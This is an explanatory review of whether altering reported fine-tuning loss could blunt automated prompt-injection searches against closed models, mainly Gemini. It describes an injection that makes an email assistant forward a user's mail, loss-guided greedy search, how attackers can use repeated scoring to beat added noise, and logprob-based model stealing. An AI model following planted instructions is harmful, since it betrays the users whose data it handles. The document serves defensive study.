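# Rounding, noising or averaging fine-tuning loss as a defence against adversarial prompt search

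## Fine-tuning services, loss values and the proposed defences

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a small set of examples, usually to make it better at one task or to give its answers a fixed style. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all sold it as a service for closed models, whose weights (the model's internal numbers) the company keeps private. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the customised model and some figures on training progress. The main figure is the fine-tuning loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the desired outputs in the examples, so a lower loss is better.

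Developers use the loss to check whether training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could also use the loss Google reported for its Gemini models to guide an automated search for prompt injections, which are texts that make a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the user's. A vendor could respond without changing the model by rounding the reported loss, adding random error to it, or returning only averages over several examples. Such changes are called output perturbation.

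### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output y after an input x is the product of these, each token taking its turn:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

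Suppose the desired output has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.1, so the model would produce this output one time in ten. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the loss is the sum of one term per token (0.693, 0.223 and 1.386), and the least probable token adds the most. An output with a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

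Now suppose a small change to the input raises the third probability from 0.25 to 0.30. The output's probability rises to 0.12, and its loss falls by 0.18 to 2.120. The improvement is visible at once in the loss, but someone reading the model's answers would need a great many of them to notice it.

A service may also divide the loss by the number of tokens, which would turn these two values into 0.768 and 0.707. The information is the same but the scale differs, so rounding to one decimal place can remove much more information on one service than on another.

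Vendors have also offered the log probability of each token, called a logprob. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a model labelling a lukewarm restaurant comment. The label "Neutral" gets a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%, and "Positive" gets −4.8219, or about 0.8%. The cross-entropy loss of an output is the negative sum of its tokens' logprobs, so a vendor that withholds logprobs but reports the loss on a single example still reveals their sum.

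### What a fine-tuning job reports

Each training example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, the minimum is 10 examples and the suggested starting point is 50. The service works through them in batches. At each step it takes one batch, computes the loss on every example in it, averages those losses, and nudges the weights in the direction that would lower the average:

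new weights = old weights − α × (gradient of the average loss)

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate, α, scales each update to the weights. Customers often control it through a multiplier on the vendor's chosen rate. A larger batch means fewer but steadier updates, according to Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*. An epoch is one full pass through the examples, and most jobs run for several.

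The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File*, a customer described three jobs with 12, 400 and 4,000 examples, run for 8, 3 and 3 epochs. Their result files had 96, 1,200 and 1,500 lines. The first two files match one line per example per epoch, but at that rate the third would have had 12,000 lines. If each line stands for one step, the third job probably used a batch size of eight. This matters for the defences because a reader can learn much less about any one example from a line that covers eight.

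Besides the training loss, developers can compute a validation loss on examples held back from training, which shows whether the model has learned something general or merely memorised the training set (overfitting). OpenAI saves a copy of the model at the end of each epoch, keeps the last three, and attaches validation figures to help the customer choose among them. Its sample record has a validation loss of 0.134.

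### Prompt injection and the need for a score

Prompt injection works because a model reads trusted and untrusted text in a single stream. Labunets and colleagues describe an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant also follows that instruction and forwards the user's mail to the attacker.

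People wrote the early prompt injections by hand. Vendors have since trained models to resist them, and a bare instruction can backfire. In experiments by Labunets and colleagues, Gemini sometimes pointed out the planted instruction to the user. An automated search looks for extra tokens that, when placed next to the instruction, make the model more likely to follow it.

Adversarial prompts are hard to find because there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion strings of just two tokens, and useful strings are longer. Nearly all of them fail, and an attacker who sees only the model's answers can't tell one failure from another. For example, if an altered prompt (a candidate) raises the probability of the attacker's desired output from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the visible answers stay the same in almost every trial. But the loss on the desired output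 falls by ln 2, about 0.69, and an attacker who can see that fall can keep the candidate and build on it.

Greedy search applies this idea repeatedly. At each step, it scores many small changes to the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Because it uses the scores only to make that choice, altering the loss hampers the search only to the extent that it changes which candidate is chosen. Reported losses can be quite inaccurate and still leave the choice unchanged.

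An attacker with a model's weights can compute gradients to identify promising token changes before trying them, while one who sees only text has to work from the model's answers. An attacker who can get a score but not the weights falls between these two. For a closed model, that score has to come from something the vendor chooses to return.

### How vendors restricted token probabilities

OpenAI's completion service once had an option, called echo, that returned the customer's own text along with the model's answer. Combined with the logprobs option, it gave a probability for every token the customer had submitted. A customer could therefore write any output and learn the probability the model assigned to it, even if the model would never have produced it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI removed the combination in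 2023 but still allowed either option alone.

Their own work led to the next round of restrictions. They combined logprobs with logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely, and recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they notified the vendors in December 2023. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited queries that used logprobs and logit bias together, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. The restriction was meant to deter model theft, but it also limited what a prompt search could use.

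Some services still returned a short list of the most likely tokens at each point in the model's own answer. Such a list is little help at the start of a prompt search, when the output the attacker wants is usually too unlikely to appear on it. Labunets and colleagues judged that these lists could not guide a search effectively.

Providers have both added and withdrawn access to logprobs. In July 2025 Google announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, its enterprise service, with up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong listed good reasons to want them, such as sending doubtful classifications to a human and checking whether an answer rests on the documents retrieved for it. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that 3.X models no longer do. According to OpenAI's *Using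 GPT-6*, developers must drop logprobs from their requests unless they turn the model's reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow.

The earlier restrictions did not cover fine-tuning loss, presumably because it was part of a different product with a different purpose. Yet the loss scores whatever output the customer puts in the training file, much as echo did before 2023. Labunets and colleagues reported this route in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the learning rate, so that a job could no longer leave the model almost unchanged, and set a minimum batch size of 4, so that a reported loss no longer corresponded to a single input.

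OpenAI is shutting down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2, and the remaining active customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. The defences remain relevant to any service that still reports a loss.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

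Researchers in two branches of privacy research studied similar questions years earlier. One branch is membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patients with a certain disease. Learning that someone's record was in the training set would nearly reveal their diagnosis. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so a detailed score helps the attacker. Researchers have therefore tried hiding or coarsening scores, then tested whether attackers could succeed without the detailed ones. Prompt search is a similar problem, but it has to choose well among many candidates repeatedly, while a membership attacker wants one yes-or-no answer about a record.

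Differential privacy starts from a guarantee and works back to the alteration. It is a mathematical limit on how much changing one record can change the distribution of what somebody releases. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, changing one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Services usually meet this limit by adding random noise scaled to the most that one record could change the released number. The limit applies to adversarial prompt search because each candidate is a record in the attacker's training file. If a service reported losses under this limit, an attacker comparing two candidates, with one independent report on each, would rank them correctly at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε))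 of the time. At ε = 0.1 that is 55%, compared with 50% by guessing. Each additional report on the same candidates loosens the limit.

### Three ways to alter the number

Labunets and colleagues doubt that a vendor could easily catch the attackers and leave the loss as it is. They write that the provider could not tell their jobs from ordinary ones, and that an attacker can disguise training data to get past a scan. This is why there is interest in making the loss less useful, which a vendor could do in three ways.

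Rounding reports the loss to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, Δ. In the three-token example above, rounding to whole numbers turns both 2.303 and 2.120 into 2, so the two candidates look equally good. Noising adds a random error with standard deviation σ to each reported loss. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with σ = 0.5, an attacker who compares one report for each of those candidates picks the better one about 60% of the time. Batch averaging reports the mean loss over a batch of examples. If the loss on one example in a batch of four falls by 0.18 and the other three losses do not change, the mean falls by less than 0.05.

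Each defence has to limit the signal available to the search while keeping the loss values useful to the developer. Rounding to whole numbers would turn the 0.134 in OpenAI's sample record into 0, and a developer choosing between saved copies of a model might see only zeros. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues noted that adding enough noise to a model's raw output scores would have stopped their attack but could also have made the models less useful.

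There seems to be no published experiment testing how rounding, noising or averaging a fine-tuning loss affects a prompt search. The case for or against each defence must therefore come from measurements of the unaltered loss, from calculation, and from neighbouring fields where researchers altered other scores. An attacker needs to see small differences in loss between similar candidates, whereas a developer mostly needs to see the trend over many steps. A vendor can obscure those differences and preserve the trend only if the trend is considerably larger.

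## The Gemini experiment: how much the reported loss helped the search

The study by Labunets and colleagues, first released in January 2025, seems to be the only published measurement of how much a reported fine-tuning loss helps someone search for prompt injections. They attacked two of Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, and then repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses. The repeat matters most for judging the defences, because an attacker would be in much the same position if a vendor altered the loss so heavily that it carried no information.

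### The tasks and the search

The 40 tasks came from Purple Llama CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta. In each one, a user asks the model about a web page, a document or some code in which an attacker has planted an instruction. For example, the user asks what a short program outputs, and the attacker has put an instruction to answer "10" in a comment in the program. The researchers left out tasks with instructions disguised by an unusual encoding, because Gemini did not follow those instructions.

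The researchers kept the planted instruction fixed and used a greedy search to find tokens to place around it, submitting the candidates as training examples. After each round, they gave the winning prompt to the model as an ordinary query and recorded how often the attack worked.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. The benchmark's own questions for the judge were too lenient, since an answer that contained "10" would count as a successful attack even if the model was explaining the trick to the user. The researchers wrote stricter questions, under which the attack failed if the answer mentioned a trick or an override. Their main figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal, averaged over 20 rounds of scoring.

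### How closely the reported loss followed the true one

Google's documentation did not explain how the service calculated its loss. The researchers compared it with the log probabilities that Google's Vertex AI returned for the model's own answers, on the assumption that both services ran the same model. They took three prompts and gradually lengthened the answer to each. The two figures rose together. The gap between them hardly changed with the length of the answer, but it differed from one prompt to another. This suggested a simple formula:

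reported loss = K(x) + total log-probability loss of output y given prompt x

K(x) depends only on the prompt. The researchers could not determine what it contains, but they suggest that the service may also have scored how well the model predicted the prompt. K(x) can be large. When they asked the model to repeat "quick brown fox" and submitted its own answer as the desired output, the reported loss was 16.08. A model should give that answer almost every time, so the true loss was probably near zero and K(x) made up nearly all of the 16.08.

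K varies between candidate prompts, so it introduces errors into the attacker's ranking of them. A constant K would not, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. Google's service was therefore already returning a somewhat noisy score, without any noise added as a defence.

The researchers checked the size of the problem in two ways. On 10 open-ended questions, the relationship between the reported loss and the log probabilities became almost perfectly linear as the answers grew longer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because long answers to unrelated questions have very different true losses, and those differences are much larger than K. Within one step of a search, the candidates share a desired output and differ by a single token, so their true losses are probably much closer.

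The other check was closer to a real search. The researchers took three questions with short, well-known answers, such as the breed of Scooby-Doo. They made 10 versions of a question by adding a random token to the end, and checked that the model still answered all of them correctly. Then they picked the version with the lowest reported loss and looked up its rank by true loss. They did this 100 times for each question. A random choice would pick each of the 10 ranks equally often, but the version with the lowest reported loss was usually among the few with the lowest true loss.

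The reported loss was informative but imperfect, at least among 10 candidates for an answer the model already gave. A real search compares far more candidates and usually targets an output that the model almost never produces at the start. The researchers did not publish how much the true losses varied across candidates in a real search, or how large the errors were relative to that variation. Without both figures, nobody can calculate how much rounding or noise would have stopped them.

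The service returned the losses in shuffled order, and the researchers' method of matching them to candidates misplaced about 7 to 8% of them. If these mistakes were spread evenly, they would have spoiled about one choice in 13. The search still worked, which is another sign that it could tolerate errors.

### What the loss contributed

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
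| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with the reported loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Gain without the loss | 16.3 points | 18.8 points |
| Further gain from the loss | 21.5 points | 20.7 points |

The reported loss added about 21 points on each model, or eight to nine more tasks out of 40. That is slightly more than half of the total gain. The remaining 16 to 19 points came from parts of the procedure that did not need a loss.

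This limits how much output perturbation could have helped. If Google had concealed the loss perfectly, the search would still have succeeded at the random-number rates of 43.8% on 1.5 Flash and 61.3% on 1.0 Pro, well above the rates for unmodified injections. That would have prevented about a third of the successes on 1.5 Flash and a quarter of those on 1.0 Pro. Partly altering the loss would presumably have prevented fewer.

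Even with the loss, the search worked less well in some scenarios. Planted instructions to send the user to a fake password-reset page succeeded on only about 10% of examples on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. The researchers suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Misleading comments in code worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 40% on 1.5 Flash. In all the other scenarios, the success rate was above 60% on both models.

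The published margins of two to four points understate the uncertainty in the 21-point figure. They cover only the variation between repeated scorings, and 40 tasks is a small sample of all possible injections. If the two searches had used separate sets of 40 tasks, the standard error on the gap between them would be up to 11 points. They used the same tasks, which should make the error smaller. The two models also gave almost the same gap, which is reassuring. The paper's reviewers raised a different concern, that the researchers had demonstrated the attack on only one service.

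### Why random numbers worked so well

A search that picked its candidates blindly still raised the success rate by 16 to 19 points. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers scored the tasks. Each task's score is the highest success rate that any prompt reached in any round, while the unmodified injection was scored only once. Suppose an injection works 30% of the time and no alteration changes that rate. If 40 altered versions are tested with 20 answers each, the best one will appear to work about 53% of the time on average. Both searches had this advantage over the unmodified injections.

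Luck is probably not the main explanation, though. The researchers also tested the prompts from the 1.0 Pro search on the same model family with the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, set to zero. At that setting the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a lucky run is unlikely. Under one version name, unmodified injections succeeded 42.5% of the time, prompts from the random-number search 62.5%, and prompts from the loss-guided search 88.0%. The search still gained 20 points without the loss, and the loss added another 25.5.

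Some of the remaining gain may come from ordinary rewriting. In 15 of the 40 tasks, the researchers thought the original instruction was ambiguous, so they started both searches with a short clarifying phrase that the unmodified injections lacked. On 1.0 Pro, the success rate of the random-number search stayed largely flat from round to round, as one would expect if most of its gain came from the starting text.

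The random-number search also used information that no change to the loss could remove. After every round, the researchers tested the current prompt on the model, and at the end they kept the prompt that had worked best. The search was therefore a simple label-only attack, which uses the model's final answers and no scores. It took about 15 minutes per task, while the loss-guided search needed 90 fine-tuning jobs per task, which took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash.

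An attacker without a usable loss could spend those hours on something else. More rounds of random changes might not achieve much, given the flat curve on Gemini 1.0 Pro, but there are better ways to search using only the model's answers. The random-number result therefore estimates how well this particular search would do if the loss were completely hidden, and a capable attacker could probably do better.

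### Prompts carried over to other models

The loss helped much less when the researchers tried the finished prompts on a different model. Loss-guided prompts from the Gemini 1.0 Pro search beat prompts chosen using random numbers by 21 to 26.5 points under other version names of the same model. On models from a different Gemini version, they led by 0 to 11 points. The search seems to have used the reported loss mostly to fit prompts to the model the loss came from.

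Gemini 2.0 Flash is the clearest case:

| Prompts tested on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Unmodified | Random numbers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the search on 1.0 Pro | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| From the search on 1.5 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

Here the changes made without using the loss raised the success rate by about 37 points, and using the loss added only about 4 more. Hiding the loss on the older models would have done very little to protect the newer one from these prompts. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash was better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Google DeepMind researchers Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, that models with better instruction-following were in some cases easier to attack.

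Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. In 8 of the 24 combinations, an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, did worse than prompts developed against the undefended model. They suspect that the defence made the search's score noisy or uneven but left the model vulnerable. Altering the fine-tuning loss would deliberately do the same. An attacker could respond by searching on a similar model with a clear score and transferring the prompts to the target.

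### Gemini since the experiment

None of these results comes from a model that customers can tune through the Gemini API today. Google's release notes (2026) show that support for Gemini 1.0 Pro ended on February 18, 2025. On May 27, less than two months after restricting the settings the attack relied on, Google shut down the last model that customers could tune through the API. It shut down the rest of the 1.5 family in September 2025 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026.

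Gemini's resistance to injection has changed as well. For Gemini 2.5, Google added training on successful attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues then ran three automated attacks on the Flash versions of 2.0 and 2.5, in which the attacker tried to make the model leak a passport number through an email or calendar tool. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
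|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, guided by log probabilities | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Rewording, guided by a probability score | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Rewording, guided by answers only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The first attack most resembles the one that used fine-tuning loss, since it also tries random tokens and keeps those that make the desired output more probable. It had direct access to the score but still almost completely failed on Gemini 2.5, even with the calendar tool, which Google had left out of the training examples. The attack that used only the model's answers did best in both scenarios. So by mid-2025, direct access to the loss did little to help this kind of search on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a score might still help an attacker who rewords prompts in natural language.

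These tests were harder than the 40 tasks because Shi and colleagues required one prompt to work across many conversations that the search had not seen, while Labunets and colleagues tailored a prompt to each task. Universal prompts can be much harder to find. For Gemini 1.5, Google had reported success rates of 0 to 9% for such prompts after 15 million queries with internal access.

Later measurements of Gemini's resistance to prompt injection are mixed. In a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5%. These are rates per human attempt, so they can't be compared with the success rate of a search that counts the best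 of many prompts. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), with reasoning set to its minimum, Gemini 3 Flash carried out 36.6% of injected instructions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 45.5%.

The most recent evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), which reports that fewer than 1% of attacks taken from the competition platform work on recent Gemini models. The researchers then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks in 100 simulated scenarios, with Google's protections outside the model switched off. The strongest attackers still found working injections against even the most robust models, and every target was significantly less resistant to more capable attackers. The agents worked from the target model's visible behaviour and had no access to a loss. The paper also cites 2026 work that found optimisation-based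 attacks to be less effective on larger and newer models.

So hiding the loss would now block one of the weaker routes to a prompt injection against Gemini. It is less clear whether this holds for other vendors' models, because these comparisons of score-guided and answer-only attacks cover only Gemini.

### Tests of altered training signals

No test of an altered fine-tuning loss as a defence had appeared by early December 2026, but two studies from that year tested alterations to related signals. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) asks whether an outsider can use a service's output scores to identify an adapter, a small set of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods add to a model. Rounding the scores left the leak essentially unchanged. Returning only the final label reduced the outsider's passive signal to chance, but also lowered the service's usefulness by 0.167 on the study's measure.

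*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) is closer to fine-tuning, because the attacker uses gradients observed during training to recover private text. The attacker recovered 94.20% of tokens without the gradients and 97.38% with them. Adding noise as large as a typical gradient value lowered the recovery rate to 96.83%, which left about four-fifths of the gain. Rounding the gradients to four bits left about two-thirds. A single loss may be easier to obscure, however, because it gives the attacker only one number per candidate. A gradient contains many numbers, which an attacker can combine so that much of the error cancels out.

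## How a greedy search behaves when its scores contain errors

The Gemini experiment compared a search guided by the reported loss with one guided by random numbers. A search guided by a rounded, noised or averaged loss would perform somewhere between the two. Statisticians and optimisation researchers have long studied how to pick from a list when the scores are unreliable, and their work gives a formula for how much progress a search loses at each level of error.

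### The average gain from one step

Suppose a greedy search scores K candidates in one step, and their true losses are normally distributed with spread s. Each reported loss is the true loss plus an independent, normally distributed error with noise scale σ. The search keeps the candidate with the lowest reported loss. The search's gain is the average true loss of all K candidates minus the true loss of the one it keeps.

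Without errors, the gain depends only on s and K. Let m(K) be the expected value of the highest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the lowest of K true losses is then m(K) × s below the mean. No simple formula for m(K) is known that covers every K, according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), but m(K) is easy to compute. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

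Errors make the reported losses vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²). The lowest reported loss is therefore about m(K) × √(s² + σ²) below the mean. Some of that distance is real and the rest is a lucky error. On average the real fraction is s² / (s² + σ²), which is the true losses' share of the total variance. Multiplying the two gives:

average gain = m(K) × s² / √(s² + σ²)

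Normal errors divide the benefit of selection by √(1 + (σ/s)²). Liu and Chamberlain (2019) derived this formula in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* for companies that choose between business proposals using uncertain estimates of their value. Arnold and Beyer give the same correction in *On the Effects of Outliers on Evolutionary Optimization* for evolution strategies, which improve a solution by trying random changes and keeping the best.

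For example, suppose 1,000 candidates have an average true loss of 5 with a spread of 0.1, and the errors have a noise scale of 0.3. The winner's reported loss would be about 3.98, an apparent improvement of 1.02, but its true loss would be about 4.90, an improvement of only 0.10. With no errors, the search would have found a candidate with a loss of about 4.68.

With 1,000 candidates, each scored once, the formula gives these gains:

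| Noise scale | Average gain | Share of the error-free gain | Chance that the winner is better than the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24s | 100% | nearly 100% |
| s | 2.29s | 71% | 99.9% |
| 3s | 1.02s | 32% | 86% |
| 10s | 0.32s | 10% | 63% |

These percentages depend only on the ratio of σ to s. A noise scale of 0.3 would severely impair the search if the candidates' losses typically differed by 0.01, but would barely affect it if they differed by 3. A vendor therefore can't choose a noise level sensibly without measuring s on its own model.

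Errors already in the loss also reduce the effect of any noise the vendor adds, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the loss is exact, adding noise with σ = s cuts the gain by 29%. If the loss already contains errors of that size, adding the same noise cuts the remaining gain by only 18%, from 2.29s to 1.87s.

### Why the search tolerates large errors

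Suppose two candidates have true losses that differ by d. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the probability that the reported losses put them in the wrong order is

Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z.

Errors are most likely to reverse candidates whose losses are close, and those reversals reduce the search's gain the least. Among 1,000 candidates, the best and second best are typically about 0.29s apart. At σ = s, errors would reverse these two about 42% of the time, but choosing the second best would reduce the gain by only 0.29s out of 3.24s. At the same noise level, two candidates 3s apart would be reversed less than 2% of the time.

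At σ = 3s, a search through 1,000 candidates would find the best one only once or twice in a hundred steps, but it would choose a better-than-average candidate in about six steps out of seven. The next step starts from whichever prompt the search chose, so a bad choice undoes some progress but does not ruin the search. If s stayed the same throughout, the search would need roughly three times as many steps as one with exact scores. Labunets and colleagues saw similar tolerance on a small scale. The candidate chosen from 10 by Gemini's reported loss was often not the best, but it was usually one of the best few.

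Engineers use the same idea deliberately in ordinal optimisation, a method for choosing between designs when accurate tests are resource-intensive. They rank many designs with a quick, noisy simulation and accept any design that is good enough. In *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model*, Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2019) calculated that when the noise scale equals the spread, the five best-looking designs out of 100 have a 90% chance of including at least one that is truly in the top 5%, compared with 23% for five designs picked at random. Similarly, an attacker who can test a shortlist of prompts on the model itself needs the loss only to put one good prompt on the list.

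A more demanding goal is much more sensitive to errors. Chin and colleagues also calculated how many candidates are enough to give a 90% chance that the best-scoring one is truly in the top 1%. When σ is about half of s, 2,188 candidates are enough. When σ is about 1.3 times s, their method gives about 108 million. Modest noise would therefore stop a prompt search that had to find exceptional candidates at every step, but a greedy search can add up many ordinary improvements.

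### Scoring fewer candidates several times

The gains in the table apply to a search that scores every candidate once. If the service adds fresh noise to each report, an attacker can submit the same candidate several times and average the results. Averaging r reports divides the variance of the error by r, which reduces the noise scale from σ to σ/√r.

A fair comparison gives both approaches the same 1,000 reported values. Scoring each candidate r times leaves only 1,000/r candidates, so m(K) falls. But it falls slowly, and at high noise the improvement in accuracy far outweighs the drop.

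| Noise scale | Gain from 1,000 candidates scored once | A near-optimal equal split | Gain from that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2.29s | 250 candidates, 4 times each | 2.52s |
| 3s | 1.02s | 50 candidates, 20 times each | 1.87s |
| 10s | 0.32s | 10 candidates, 100 times each | 1.09s |
| 100s | 0.03s | 5 candidates, 200 times each | 0.16s |

At σ = 10s, fresh noise cuts the gain to about a third of its error-free value when the attacker uses the best allocation, compared with about a tenth when the attacker scores everything once. A vendor that tested its noise only against single scoring would overestimate the protection by a factor of more than three, so a fair test uses the attacker's best allocation.

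Too much repetition also hurts. At σ = 10s, scoring five candidates 200 times each gives only 0.95s, because there are too few candidates to choose from. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that, for a simple search on a standard test problem, increasing the number of repeats can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem, and then make it exponential again.

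How much it helps to score each candidate repeatedly also depends on how the search uses the scores. Arnold and Beyer report that strategies that combine many winning solutions do better with more candidates than with repeated scoring, in contrast to earlier results for strategies that keep a single winner. A greedy search keeps one winner, and there is no obvious way to average several token strings.

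Even the equal splits in the table understate what a skilled attacker could do, because they keep scoring candidates that already look bad. Sequential halving, a method from research on best-arm identification (finding the best of several options from noisy trials), avoids this by scoring every option a few times, dropping the worse half, and spending more trials on the survivors. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) adapts it to options with different amounts of noise. For methods of this family, the bound on the probability of missing the best option has roughly the form exp(−n/H), where n is the number of trials and H measures the difficulty of the problem, which depends on the number of options, their noise and the gaps between them. However, uneven scoring takes several rounds, and on a fine-tuning service each round means waiting for another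 job.

Large enough noise still works, because repetition helps the attacker only up to a point. When noise is very high, the best equal split of N reported values gives a gain of about 0.52 × √N × s²/σ, so an attacker facing twice the noise needs four times as many reports to make the same progress. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, found that the number of queries needed to attack an image classifier also rises roughly with the square of the noise scale. Noise would therefore protect a fine-tuning service better if the vendor also limited how many losses a customer could collect, or charged enough for each one.

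### Where the calculation could mislead

The formula gives the gain over the average candidate, but the search has to improve on its current prompt. Once a prompt is partly optimised, most random changes probably make it worse. Suppose the average candidate's loss is 1s higher than the current prompt's. At σ = 3s, a search that scored 1,000 candidates once each would barely improve the prompt. At σ = 10s, its loss would rise by about 0.68s per step, whereas the attacker who scored 10 candidates 100 times each would still make slight progress. Noise could therefore stop a search altogether at a level where the table suggests only a slowdown.

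A search can protect itself by keeping its current prompt unless a new one scores better. But if it never re-scores its current solution, one lucky score can survive for many steps and block real improvements, causing long periods of stagnation, as Arnold and Beyer describe in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*. Even so, in their model a search that never re-scored its current solution gained more per step than one that did so every time, because the inflated score also kept out bad replacements.

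The spread s also usually shrinks during a search. Many token changes may lower the loss early on, but there is less left to gain as the prompt improves. If the vendor's noise stays the same, σ/s rises and progress slows further. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) shows that a fixed number of repeats can preserve fast progress when the noise shrinks quickly enough near the optimum, but a vendor has no reason to let that happen. Constant noise would then limit how low the search could push the loss, which would help only if the attack did not already work at that loss.

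Real losses are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. Most token changes may do almost nothing while a few help a great deal, and a search could find those few despite heavy noise. Suppose one candidate out of 1,000 has a loss 10s below the mean, where s is the spread of the others. At σ = 3s, that candidate would have the lowest reported loss nearly half the time, so the average gain would be at least four times the 1.02s in the table. A vendor relying on this kind of calculation should check the full distribution of losses, not just its standard deviation.

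The distribution of the errors matters too. Arnold and Beyer studied Cauchy noise, which produces frequent extreme outliers. The average of many Cauchy errors varies as much as a single error, so averaging repeated scores doesn't make them more accurate. But Cauchy noise would be a poor defence, because an attacker could take the median of repeated scores, which does become more accurate, and the outliers would make a developer's loss curve hard to read.

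Finally, the errors may not be independent. An error shared by every candidate drops out of the formula. If an error differs between candidates but stays the same each time the service scores the same candidate, re-scoring would not help, and at σ = 10s the attacker would be back to 0.32s. The prompt-dependent term that Labunets and colleagues inferred in Gemini's loss was probably an error of this second kind, though evidently too small to stop their search.

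## What membership inference research learned about hiding and altering scores

Researchers have far more experimental evidence about altering scores in membership inference than about altering fine-tuning loss. Since 2016, they have rounded, flattened, noised and withheld the scores that attackers rely on, then attacked the models again. Several of these defences looked strong at first but much weaker once attackers adapted to them.

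### Guessing membership from a loss

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple attack that exploits models' tendency to have lower loss on their training records. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a cut-off.

They measure success with a game. A fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to guess which it is. The attacker's advantage is

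advantage = share of members called members − share of non-members called members

This equals twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing at random has an advantage of zero.

The best cut-off is the loss at which members and non-members are equally likely. Suppose a model predicts a number with normally distributed errors, whose standard deviation is twice as large on new records as on training records. The formula from Yeom and colleagues then gives an advantage of 0.32, or an accuracy of 66%. If the errors are equally large on both, the advantage is zero. The attack therefore works best on overfitted models.

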